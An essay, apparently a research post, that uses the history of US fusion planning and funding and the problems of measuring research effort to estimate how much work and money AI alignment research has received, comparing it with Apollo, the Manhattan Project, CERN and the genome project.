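No budget in the plan produces a reactor before about 1990, because each big machine depends on results from the one before. Logic III begins with the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which the planners expected to start up in 1981. Work on a larger test reactor would run from 1979 to 1985. An experimental power reactor would follow from 1985 to 1991 and the demonstration reactor from 1991 to 1998, each begun in the year its predecessor was due to be finished.

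Three projects of six or seven years, one after another, take 19 years. Extra money can shorten each one or let them overlap. Overlapping them adds risk because it means designing a machine before the results it depends on have arrived. But a bigger budget also reduces risk by paying for more experiments. The planners said they could not work out which effect was larger.

The planners also allowed for the physics turning out better or worse than expected. In 1979 they would grade the tokamak results as good, fair or poor. With good results, they could go straight to an experimental power reactor and have the demonstration reactor by 1995. With disappointing results, they would need another large experiment first and would finish in 2005. If the physics and the engineering were both poor, they would reassess in 1982, and the plan gives no finishing date.

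All these dates assume Logic III funding. The physics results alone could therefore shift the reactor's date by ten years, almost as much as the difference between Logic II and Logic IV. The cost totals cover only the reference case, in which the results are good enough for the program to continue.

### When a small budget never adds up

The planners wrote that a practical fusion power system "might never be built" at the pace of Logic I, whereas the fixed-effort model implies that any steady budget is eventually enough.

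This is the idea of a minimum effective funding level, below which a field can keep working indefinitely without reaching its goal. The budget tables suggest how this could happen. Money goes first to running costs, and what is left may not be enough to complete the next machine, which is useless until it is finished.

Suppose a programme needs $300 million a year to keep its laboratories open and $5 billion for the machines on the way to a reactor. If machines can be paid for out of savings, the results are:

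| Yearly budget | Years to pay for the machines | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Never | No limit |
| $350 million | 100 | $35 billion |
| $400 million | 50 | $20 billion |
| $600 million | 17 | $10 billion |
| $900 million | 8 | $7.5 billion |

When the budget is near the minimum, a small increase saves decades and lowers the total cost. Far above the minimum, the same increase saves less time. The example ignores the time needed for construction and experiments, which would limit how short the time in the last row could be.

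By the end of the century, a single large fusion project was expected to cost more than the United States spent on magnetic fusion in a year. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history by a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, cites estimates of $0.5 billion to $3 billion for each project at the stage just before a demonstration reactor. The whole American magnetic fusion programme received $250 million in 2000, so at that rate a $3 billion machine would have taken its entire budget for 12 years.

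The minimum can change, though. A programme can close old experiments to pay for a new one, several countries can share the cost, and a cheaper design or better tools can make the next machine affordable. "Never" is therefore too strong unless nothing else changes. The minimum also depends on whether progress requires large expenses that can't be split up. Mathematicians, for example, don't need $3 billion to develop their next idea. In alignment, research that needs access to the largest AI systems probably has a much higher minimum than theoretical work.

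Cumulative effort can be a misleading way to compare fields. Two fields could each have spent $10 billion, one over 15 years on successively larger machines and the other over 50 years on keeping its laboratories open. The second might be no closer to a reactor than it was after its first decade.

### What Congress paid

The administration almost immediately chose a slower pace than Logic III. Congress objected, and in 1980 it passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, recalls that the Act called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. President Carter signed it that October, a month before losing the election. According to Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), the government never implemented the Act's provisions.

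Rowberg lists what Congress appropriated each year. Here are some of those figures beside the plan's, all in millions of 1978 dollars:

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1994 | 689 | 1,030 | 161 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 99 |
| Total, 1978–98 | 10,949 | 15,514 | 4,542 |

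For the first two years the programme received slightly more than Logic II required. Its funding fell behind in 1980 and never caught up. By 1998, when the Logic III reactor was due to start, Congress had provided 29% of the money Logic III required and 41% of what Logic II would have spent by then. After adjusting for inflation, the 1998 budget was little more than half what it had been when the plan was written.

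Rowberg thinks the government turned down the faster schedules probably mainly because of their annual cost. In the 1979 estimate, opening the plant five years earlier raised the total cost by less than 2%, but it raised peak annual spending from $700 million to more than $1 billion.

Other causes had little to do with fusion. Oil prices fell from their peaks of the late 1970s, so a new source of energy seemed less urgent. In the 1990s Congress wanted to cut federal spending and reduced the fusion budget by about a third in a single year. The government built no major fusion machine to follow TFTR. It cancelled two proposed successors, shut TFTR down in 1997, and withdrew in 1998 from ITER, an international project to design a much larger tokamak.

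### The 1990 revision

In March 1990, before the worst of these cuts, the heads of several American fusion laboratories produced a new estimate, *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990). They put the cost of the whole programme, from its beginning to a working demonstration reactor, at $29 billion in 1990 dollars. By their count, the country had already spent about $11 billion and had $18 billion left to spend, though Rowberg's figures put past spending nearer $10 billion. Under the plan, the reactor would operate in about 2020.

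On the same basis, the laboratory heads restated the 1976 estimate as $36 billion. The new plan was cheaper because it focused on fewer things and relied more on other countries, so the lower figure doesn't mean fusion had turned out to be easier. The date had also slipped, from 22 years away for the Logic III reactor in 1976 to 30 years away for its replacement in 1990.

The new schedule required the budget to rise to about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s. In 1995 it was about $320 million in 1990 dollars, and a year later about $205 million. In the first ten years of the plan, Congress provided roughly $2.5 billion of the remaining $18 billion. The United States spent $15.8 billion in 2000 dollars on magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000.

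No demonstration reactor had been built anywhere by the end of 2020. The United States had rejoined ITER, which is under construction in France and isn't due to run on full fusion fuel until the late 2030s. In December 2022 an American laser facility, using a different method, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid. Private companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, but none sells fusion electricity. The United States had not replaced the 1976 plan with anything as concrete. Fusion Power Associates' *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Program Plan Posted* (2021) noted that someone still had to write a detailed plan with milestones, costs and a target date.

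### Starved, or harder than expected?

Many fusion researchers think the field is late because governments underfunded it. Dean argued this in both histories of the programme. The earlier one, *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, appeared under a summary blaming a "weak-willed government". The government paid less than a third of what the planners said the plan would cost, and most of the machines in it were never built. Dean also thought it likely that one of the cancelled tokamaks would have achieved ignition, meaning a plasma that keeps itself hot, by 2004. Dean helped write the original plan and went on to run Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion research, so this is an insider's view, but the funding figures are not in doubt.

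The other explanation is that the planners underestimated how hard the physics was. In the 1950s researchers had predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. A more modest goal was scientific breakeven, the point at which a plasma releases as much fusion energy as it took to create the conditions for fusion. According to GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, officials in 1973 expected breakeven in the late 1970s, but by 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s.

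Those dates slipped while fusion funding was growing. According to GAO, federal funding for all kinds of fusion between 1974 and 1979 was nearly one and a half times the total for the previous 23 years. TFTR is an even better test, because the government did pay for it. Officials expected it to reach breakeven, but as of 2000 the best result from any large tokamak was about 60% of the way there. A lack of money for later machines can't explain a shortfall in one already built, although more generous funding might have improved it sooner.

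GAO also listed engineering problems that would remain after breakeven. For example, with the materials of the time, radiation would wear out a reactor's inner wall within ten years. Experts from the electricity industry worried that tokamaks were too complicated to make economical power stations.

The lack of a fusion reactor can't settle whether money can buy time. As with the early technical work on alignment, failure so far shows only that the problem needs more effort than it has had. After spending $4.5 billion, the government would have no reactor whether the full price was $15.5 billion, as the planners thought, or $100 billion. It would have had to spend the money to find out which figure was right.

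The two explanations are also connected, because slow progress was one of the reasons for the cuts. In the early 1980s officials began telling Congress that practical fusion was 40 or 50 years away, and Rowberg sees the realisation that it would take decades as a turning point in how Congress treated the programme. If the physics was harder than expected, it would have delayed the reactor both directly and by reducing funding. A low budget and a late reactor are therefore not enough to tell how much of the delay came from the physics and how much from the lack of money.

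Spending in other countries is some evidence against the simplest version of the starvation story, in which the only problem was the total amount of money. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration estimated in 1976 that Americans were doing about a third of the world's fusion work, measured in working years. If that share held until 1998 and the work cost about the same everywhere, the world spent about $13.6 billion in 1978 dollars over the period of the plan, close to the full price of Logic III. This estimate is very rough and may be too low, since Rowberg reports that the European and Japanese programmes had become considerably larger than the American one by 2000.

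There may still be a minimum effective funding level. The United States, Europe and Japan each built a large tokamak of the same generation, but none of them built the next one. They may have spent enough in total to follow the plan but too little individually to finish it.

Success by a private company wouldn't vindicate the 1976 planners either. Some of today's designs depend on magnets made from high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986, and benefit from computers that nobody could have bought in 1976 at any price. A reactor built with these technologies would show that fusion power is possible, but part of the wait may have been for other fields to catch up.

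Fusion's seventy-odd years are a poor base rate for how long a hard problem takes, because the date of the first reactor depended partly on the price of oil. Measuring funding instead gives only a lower limit, because a demonstration reactor needs more money than anyone has yet spent on it, or at least more than anyone has spent in one place.

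## Whether past fields' effort can be measured

American fusion research is one of the easier fields to measure in dollars, because the government paid for most of it and published the amounts. But the laboratory heads and Rowberg still disagreed by about a billion dollars over how much the country had spent by 1990. Most older fields have no financial accounts. A sceptic can accept that effort drives progress and still prefer to compare fields by dates, because a founding paper usually has its year printed on it, while the number of people who worked on a problem has to be estimated later and may be wrong by a factor of ten.

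### Gaps in the records

Hardly anyone counted researchers before the twentieth century. *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) compiles US census figures from 1890 to 1950, but only for engineers and chemists. Because the census recorded occupations, those figures include chemists who tested soap for factories as well as those who did research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment, Education, and Earnings of American Men of Science* (1951) covers the country's leading scientists, who were only some of the people doing research.

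Even a complete list of a field's researchers wouldn't show how much time each person spent on research. James Joule's experiments on heat count toward the total effort for the steam engine, but he also helped run the family brewery, and nobody recorded how he divided his time between the two.

Occasional contributors complicate headcounts in modern fields too. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), the historian Derek de Solla Price reported that most authors who publish only one or two papers never publish again. He thought science grew by about 7% a year because arrivals added 17% and departures removed 10%. He also estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand would write half the papers and do 70% to 80% of the important work. Counting everyone instead of this core would make the headcount a thousand times larger but add only the remaining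 20% to 30% of the important work.

Counting papers underestimates effort when research is secret. Price's *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) found that the world wars prevented more physics papers than they stimulated. Someone who measured effort this way would conclude that physicists did less in the early 1940s, when governments were hiring them to build radar and the atomic bomb.

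Companies have their own reasons not to disclose their research effort, and even the surveys they answer have limits. For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues used an American industry survey that covers American companies' research everywhere and foreign companies' research in the United States. It omits foreign companies' research in their own countries, but drugs discovered there can still win American approval and count as output.

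### The price of light

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how far the price of light has fallen over the centuries. Bloom and colleagues wanted to compare that fall with the research behind it, as they had done for computer chips, but gave up because they couldn't construct a suitable research series. As Erdil and colleagues recount, light became cheaper partly through research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Counting only research on lamps would leave out the generators, but counting all research on generators would overstate the effort behind lighting, because generators also powered factories and railways, and no record shows what share of that research to attribute to lighting.

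Bloom and colleagues dropped the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, the efficiency of solar panels and the price of sequencing a human genome because they could measure the results but not the research effort. People like to use famous technologies like these as base rates. The remaining cases, such as chips and crops, have unusually good records and may be unusual in other ways.

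Research effort is hard to measure even when records are good. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were, so Bloom and colleagues had to decide how much of the company's later research to count. They tried several rules, which is one reason their estimates of the growth in chip research range so widely. Their main estimate of the increase since the early 1970s also changed between drafts, from more than 75-fold in January 2017 to 18-fold by that September. Estimates for the age of steam need much wider margins of error, given that this one changed by a factor of four for an industry whose companies publish their research budgets.

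Bloom and colleagues found that chip research had become less productive. Borrowed results weaken that finding only a little, because an idea that chipmakers took from another branch of materials science would make chip research look more productive. Borrowing is a bigger problem when comparing two fields' total effort. A field that borrows most of its results will seem to have needed little effort, and its total will be a poor guide to the effort required by a field that has to work everything out for itself.

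### Papers, patents, doctorates and wages

Without headcounts, analysts usually count papers instead. Price thought it reasonable to assume that the number of papers in a year is proportional to the number of people doing research, and rough calculations for recent years were consistent with this. He also warned that a paper can appear long after the research was done, and that giving every paper equal weight works only if the mix of good and bad papers stays about the same.

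Since Price's time, the number of papers has grown faster than the number of researchers. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, reports that the number of papers published each year doubled about every nine years in the second half of the twentieth century. The number of doctorates awarded each year has doubled only about every 18 years since 1961, and the number of patents about every 19. Over fifty years, those rates give a 47-fold increase in papers, a 7-fold increase in doctorates and a 6-fold increase in patents. Davidson's preferred growth rate for AI came from a count of papers, so it may overstate growth in the number of researchers.

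Doctorates seem closer to a headcount, but many people with a doctorate leave research, and Joule never earned a degree. Gastfriend found doctorate figures for only five countries. Most went back only to 1999, so he estimated the earlier years with straight lines.

Patent counts depend on institutions as well as inventors. Erdil and colleagues worry about changes in patent law, and political upheaval can distort the counts too. Soviet patent grants fell almost to zero in 1991, although engineering work continued.

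Analysts can also divide research spending by a graduate's wage, as Bloom and colleagues did. If a laboratory spends $10 million a year and graduates earn $100,000, it counts as 100 "effective researchers", even if it employs 40 people and spends the rest on equipment. This measure has the advantage of including equipment, but it can't be compared with a plain headcount from another field. Doubling a large field's budget also may not double its research because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, some of the extra money may go on higher prices for the same people and materials.

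The method also needs long data series on research spending and graduates' pay, and both get worse further back in time. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues used a spending series that is mostly research and development but also includes the cost of making music, books and films. They had no figures for graduates' pay in the 1930s, so they estimated it from national income per person.

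### How few scientists there used to be

Rough figures are enough to show how small science once was. Price calculated that it had grown by a factor of nearly a million between Newton's time and the 1960s, doubling every 10 to 15 years. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, he concluded that 80% to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. If the number of people becoming scientists doubles every 15 years, and each lives for another 45, living scientists outnumber dead ones by seven to one.

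By commonly quoted estimates, the world had no more than about 300 scientists in 1766 and about 1,000 in 1800. Estimates for 1900 range from 50,000 to 100,000. If the growth between 1766 and 1800 was typical of the century, all eighteenth-century scientists together did fewer than 30,000 researcher-years of work, which is close to the upper estimate for alignment alone.

These numbers depend on who counts as a scientist. A review of Price's work in The New York Review of Books gave a doubling time of 20 years for very good scientific work, compared with 10 to 15 for science in general. Over three centuries, doubling every 15 years gives growth by a factor of about a million, compared with about 33,000 for doubling every 20 years. The estimates also probably leave out the eighteenth century's instrument-makers and engineers. But even if the estimates for that period are ten times too low,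 a century of research then involved far less work than a century now.

### Where to draw the boundary

Price called the boundaries of research fields "hazy and shifting", and in a young field they can affect the estimate of effort more than anything else. In an invented example, a field starts with five full-time specialists and grows by 25% a year. Every year, another 400 people in neighbouring fields each spend a quarter of their time on the same problem, which adds 100 full-time equivalents.

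| | Specialists only | With neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in year 1 (FTE) | 5 | 105 |
| Researchers in year 10 (FTE) | 37 | 137 |
| Researchers in year 20 (FTE) | 347 | 447 |
| Average growth in researchers | 25% a year | 8% a year |
| Researcher-years after 5 years | 41 | 541 |
| Researcher-years after 20 years | 1,715 | 3,715 |

After five years, including the neighbours makes the total 13 times larger. After 20 years, including them roughly doubles the total, and after another decade it would add only about a fifth if the number of specialists kept growing at the same rate. So where the boundary is drawn affects the total less as a field grows.

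The growth rate is a bigger problem for anyone who measures progress by percentage growth in effort. In year 20, the specialists' cumulative effort grows by 25%, while the broader total grows by 14%. By Davidson's conversion, the same year's work counts as 5.4 typical years of progress using the specialists' total and 3.0 using the broader one.

Erdil and colleagues explain that narrow counts of new fields grow fastest because they start from a lower base. To measure the effort behind a chess program, an analyst could count the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The first group may have had almost no members when the second already had hundreds, so each newcomer increases it by a much larger percentage.

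Some of the growth comes from counting existing work for the first time. Suppose that in year 10 of the example, 40 of the neighbours take full-time jobs in the new field. The narrow count more than doubles, from 37 to 77. But together those people were already doing the equivalent of ten full-time jobs on the problem, so the broad count rises by only 30, or about a fifth. When a field gets its own name, conferences and grants, many of its new members may have worked on it already.

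### Fields that failed

Effort estimates mostly come from fields that people remember. Price could trace the theory of determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, because the mathematician Thomas Muir had thought it worth writing a long history of the field with a full bibliography. Few people write such histories of fields that came to nothing. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy and published almost none of them. Less famous people's failures are harder to find, and some will have appeared in the many journals that Price noted had closed after an issue or two.

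Leaving out failed fields underestimates the effort needed per success. Suppose five fields each succeeded after 5,000 researcher-years and researchers abandoned five others after the same amount. Counting only the successful fields gives 5,000 researcher-years per success, but all ten fields together took 50,000 to produce five successes, or 10,000 per success.

Base rates in calendar years have this bias too, but it is easier to correct there because including an unfinished field requires only its start date. Snodin could therefore include the two fields that had not become self-sustaining. To include them in a measure of effort, he would also have needed to know how many people were still working on them, and people are least likely to keep that count in a field that has lost its funding.

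### Dates are disputed too

Calendar time, the sceptic's alternative, is also uncertain because it depends on when a field is said to have begun. Moving the start date of clean meat changed its time to establishment from 63 years to 8. Secrecy can hide when a field began as well as how many people worked in it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Until then, histories generally dated the field from a paper published in 1976.

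Disputes over when a field began can change its age much more than its total output, as Muir's bibliography of determinants shows. The bibliography begins in 1693, but Price dated the field's growth from 1760 because only a few papers had appeared before then. From 1760 to 1880, the total number of papers doubled every 11.8 years. In 1880 the field was therefore either 120 or 187 years old, but its total output was roughly 1,150 papers in both cases because the early decades contributed so little. On Price's curve, the total had reached only 34 by 1820.

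Disputed end dates, by contrast, affect measured effort more than calendar age. Ending the count in 1868 instead of 1880 would cut the field's age by 10% but halve its number of papers. An effort measure is therefore much more sensitive to an uncertain end date than to an uncertain start date. People rarely agree on the year a field matured, so this is a real weakness, and better headcounts wouldn't fix it.

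### When a rough estimate is enough

A rough total is useful when the difference between two fields is much larger than the likely error, as it is for rocketry and P versus NP. But the estimates for alignment and steam-engine safety are so close that a fivefold error in either could reverse their order, so a claim that one has had twice as much work as the other is unreliable.

If a field has long grown by 20% a year, a threefold error in the total effort it needs changes the estimate of when it matures by only about six years. Many disputes over when a field began span more years than that.

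Some comparisons need only an upper limit on past effort. An upper limit can test, for example, the argument that a new field should expect to take about a hundred years to mature because a branch of eighteenth-century science did. No surviving record gives the number of people in that branch, but it can't have used more researcher-years than all of science had available over the same period. If the total for all of science was fewer than 30,000 researcher-years, a modern field with 3,000 full-time researchers would match it within ten years.

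## How alignment's headcount and budget compare with past fields

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were doing technical research on AI safety and another 100 were doing non-technical work such as policy and governance. In 2025, McAleese's estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. AI safety is a wider field than alignment, so the technical count includes people who test AI models for dangerous abilities or defend them against misuse.

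### How McAleese counted

McAleese made a list of organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profile and published work, and guessed how many FTEs it had. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations. The 67 that were still active had 604 researchers between them. McAleese also worked out a total for every year since 2010 and fitted a curve that grows by 21% a year.

Most organisations don't publish their past staff numbers, so the 2025 estimate assumes that each has always been its present size. It lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, so it also counts 30 there when the company began in 2010. One reader who was in the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worldwide were doing this research then. McAleese's method gave about 50 for that year, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

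Inflated figures for the early years also make growth look slower than it was. In 2022 McAleese had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from almost nothing, and estimated growth of 28% a year. By Davidson's conversion, a year of growth at that rate counts as nearly six typical years instead of four and a half.

Other readers thought the present-day numbers were too low. The list has 40 researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader believed that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, put its technical staff at 18, not 10 as listed. The same reader pointed out that the list omitted several Chinese groups, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the word "safety".

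McAleese has also revised the totals for past years upward. The first estimate had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the second had more than 100. Some of that increase comes from the new assumption about staffing, and some from organisations that McAleese noticed only after they had existed for years. One reader calculated that if McAleese keeps finding people late at the same rate, the real number in 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher than the latest count, or between 900 and 1,200.

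Counts of conference papers suggest that a correction of that size is reasonable. Researchers used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It classed 9 papers from 2019 and 744 from 2025 as AI safety. The 2026 count was 999 from only two of the conferences, because the third had not yet taken place. Five of the 9 papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the researchers could check.

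If each of the other 800 or so papers took one researcher-year, their authors did more work than everyone on McAleese's list combined. But one researcher-year per paper is only a guess, and the model classified papers by their titles and abstracts. Some of these papers are about making AI systems robust to misleading inputs, which researchers studied long before many of them called it safety.

### Who is counting in 2026?

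Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. Growth of 21% would take 604 researchers to about 730, and doubling that to allow for uncounted researchers gives about 1,460.

The companies could narrow the range by reporting their safety headcounts, but most don't. A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked AI developers how many full-time-equivalent technical staff each of their safety research teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, reporting "10+" for a team that works on the safety of current products.

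Olson (2026), in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. About 200 of them were reportedly at OpenAI, more than ten times McAleese's figure for the company. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because a "safety" job can mean research on future systems, blocking abusive users or writing policy. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus. If one in ten of them did safety research, Anthropic would have almost as many technical safety researchers as McAleese found worldwide a year earlier.

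### How much work has alignment had?

Suppose the number of technical researchers always grew by 21% a year and reached 604 in 2025. With steady growth, the total so far is the latest headcount divided by the continuous growth rate:

604 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3,200 researcher-years

The total is therefore only about five times the latest year's headcount. It changes with both the number of people today and the number at the start:

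| Researchers in 2025 | Researchers in 2015 | Growth per year | Researcher-years to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604 | 90 (on the 21% curve) | 21% | 3,200 |
| 604 | 30 | 35% | 2,000 |
| 1,208 | 180 | 21% | 6,300 |
| 1,208 | 90 | 30% | 4,700 |
| 1,208 | 30 | 45% | 3,300 |

Doubling every year's headcount doubles the total. But if McAleese missed people mainly in recent years, and the field really was tiny in 2015, the two errors nearly cancel.

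The total can also be worked out without a curve, by adding up each organisation's researcher-years. A slightly different version of McAleese's list, with 620 active researchers, gives about 3,500 researcher-years if each organisation was always its present size, and about 1,900 if each grew steadily from one person.

Counts made at the time were lower still. Commentators put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 30 in 2017 and 50 in 2020, whereas the 21% growth curve gives about 130 and 230. A curve that rises from 30 in 2017 to 604 in 2025 gives a total of 1,600 researcher-years. That is probably too low, since the early counts will have missed people who appeared on later lists.

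A plausible range for technical work up to 2025 is roughly 2,000 to 6,000 researcher-years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a much higher midpoint of 10,000, although its full range starts at 3,600. Some of the difference arises because the essay counts people who spend only part of their time on safety, including many who don't work for a safety organisation. It also includes non-technical work. If the number of non-technical people grew by 30% a year to reach 500 in 2025, they would add about 1,900 researcher-years. If it rose to 500 in a straight line from zero in 2010, they would add about 3,800. Readers thought the non-technical count was too high. An employee of one Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks from very advanced AI.

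If alignment is 10% done, a lower estimate of the work so far doesn't imply an earlier finish, because it lowers the estimate of the work remaining by the same proportion. The growth rate matters more. In the fixed-effort model, a field that is 10% done needs another 12 years at 21% growth but fewer than eight at 35%. An estimate of 30 alignment researchers in 2015 instead of 90 implies faster growth since then, and therefore an earlier finish if that growth continues, even though less work has been done so far.

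### Money has grown faster than staff

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grants reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

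Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares it with the other grant-makers. These are the figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
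| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another, which passes it on. The 2025 total leaves out Astralis, although it was already making grants. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure because it includes a fund for other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain entry. The foundation said in June that it was finalising grants, but it hadn't published a list of them by November.

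A commitment can also pay for several years of work. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If each sum is spread evenly, about $58 million of the $138 million pays for a year that both commitments cover. The funding committed to a field can therefore triple well before the amount of research does.

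Governments and companies pay for work that the table mostly leaves out. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50 technical FTEs on McAleese's list, more than any other organisation. It also runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university researchers awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years.

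AI companies' spending on their own safety research is mostly unknown, and it could exceed all the funding counted above. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a newspaper report that thezvi quotes. If a tenth of that went to safety experiments, Anthropic spent more on them than all the grant-makers in the table combined gave that year.

The $566 million for 2025 comes to about half a million dollars for each of the 1,100 people McAleese counted. The figure per grant-funded person is higher, since companies and governments employ some of those people, but the money also pays for computing, training courses and events. At half a million dollars each, the 2026 commitments would support about 3,600 people, but there is no sign that the field grew that much in a year.

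Coefficient Giving, which has put the most money into the field, explains part of the difference. It has encouraged organisations to ask for more computing and for higher salaries to compete for staff, and neither necessarily adds a researcher. It also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. One of its reasons for spending sooner is a short version of the calendar argument: "organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans".

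Alignment's apparent age now depends heavily on whether it is measured in money or people. Before the recent jump in funding, someone in the field guessed that twenty years of spending on technical and governance work totaled less than one year's budget at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or under about $1.5 billion. If that was right, the commitments for 2026 more than double the total in one year, which is more than 16 typical years of progress by Davidson's conversion. Measured in researchers, the same year counts as only four and a half typical years if their number grew by 21%.

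### Next to Apollo and the Manhattan Project

People who want more work on alignment often call for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2009 that the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo about $98 billion over 14, both in 2008 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about half between 2008 and 2025.

The Human Genome Project, which read out the full sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003, cost American taxpayers $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the government institute that led it. CERN receives roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year from its member states. In 2025 dollars, the comparison looks like this:

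| | Total cost | Average per year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $33 billion | $6.6 billion | 130,000 at its peak |
| Apollo | $147 billion | $10.5 billion | 400,000 at its peak |
| Human Genome Project | $6.4 billion | $0.5 billion | No official total |
| CERN | Still running | $1.5 billion | About 2,700 staff and over 12,000 visiting researchers |
| AI safety grants, 2025 | – | $0.57 billion | About 1,100 |
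| AI safety grants, 2026 | – | $1.85 billion (expected) | Unknown |

Alignment funding is now comparable to that of some large scientific projects. Grants for AI safety in 2025 slightly exceeded the genome project's average annual cost, and commitments for 2026 are larger than CERN's annual budget but less than a fifth of Apollo's annual average. These comparisons somewhat overstate AI safety's relative funding, because the genome figure excludes laboratories funded by other governments and charities, and some of the AI safety money will be spent in later years.

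The headcounts are much further apart. At its peak, Apollo supplied 3,200 worker-years, as many as the 21% curve gives for all technical AI safety research up to 2025, in three days:

400,000 × 3/365 ≈ 3,300

Apollo's 400,000 people would have supplied 3,200 person-years of work in about three days, but most of them worked for contractors that built and tested rockets, spacecraft and ground equipment. Few were trying to find out something that nobody knew. If only 1% were researchers in the same sense as McAleese's people, the programme would have needed nearly ten months to supply 3,200 researcher-years. The 1% is invented, and halving it would double the time, so the comparison is worth little until someone sorts Apollo's workforce by what they did.

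According to the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project after the war, more than four fifths of the project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the material for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4%. That is a little over $1 billion in 2025 dollars, less than funders expected to commit to AI safety in 2026 alone.

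Los Alamos could not have built a bomb without the Manhattan Project's factories. Alignment research similarly depends on the expensive computing centres where companies train the models that researchers study, but nobody includes their cost in alignment's budget. That budget should be compared with Los Alamos alone unless at least part of the computing cost is added, in which case it can be compared with the whole Manhattan Project. Both comparisons are defensible, and they differ by a factor of about 25.

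CERN's headcount overstates its researcher-years, because most of its 12,000 visiting researchers have jobs at universities, where they also teach and have other work. If each gives a quarter of the year to CERN, they supply 3,000 researcher-years annually, about as many as technical AI safety had received in its whole history by 2025. If each gives half, they supply that many in about six months. A CERN-sized alignment field might use many of its researcher-years less productively, because particle physics is older and had a long-established theory to test.

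Crowding makes all these gaps matter less. Apollo had about 670 times as many people at its peak as McAleese counted in technical AI safety. A workforce that much larger makes a field progress about 26 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and less than four times as fast if λ is 0.2. The lowest estimates of λ may not apply to a field of 600 people, though.

The big projects also faced a different kind of problem than alignment does. The genome project's leaders knew what a finished sequence would look like and could estimate how much remained. They could turn money into results by buying more sequencing machines and improving them. Alignment researchers have received funding before agreeing on what to build with it.

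### When AI does the research

All these totals count people, but AI models now do some of the work that researchers did a few years ago. A researcher-year in 2026 therefore isn't the same amount of work as one in 2020, even in the same laboratory.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

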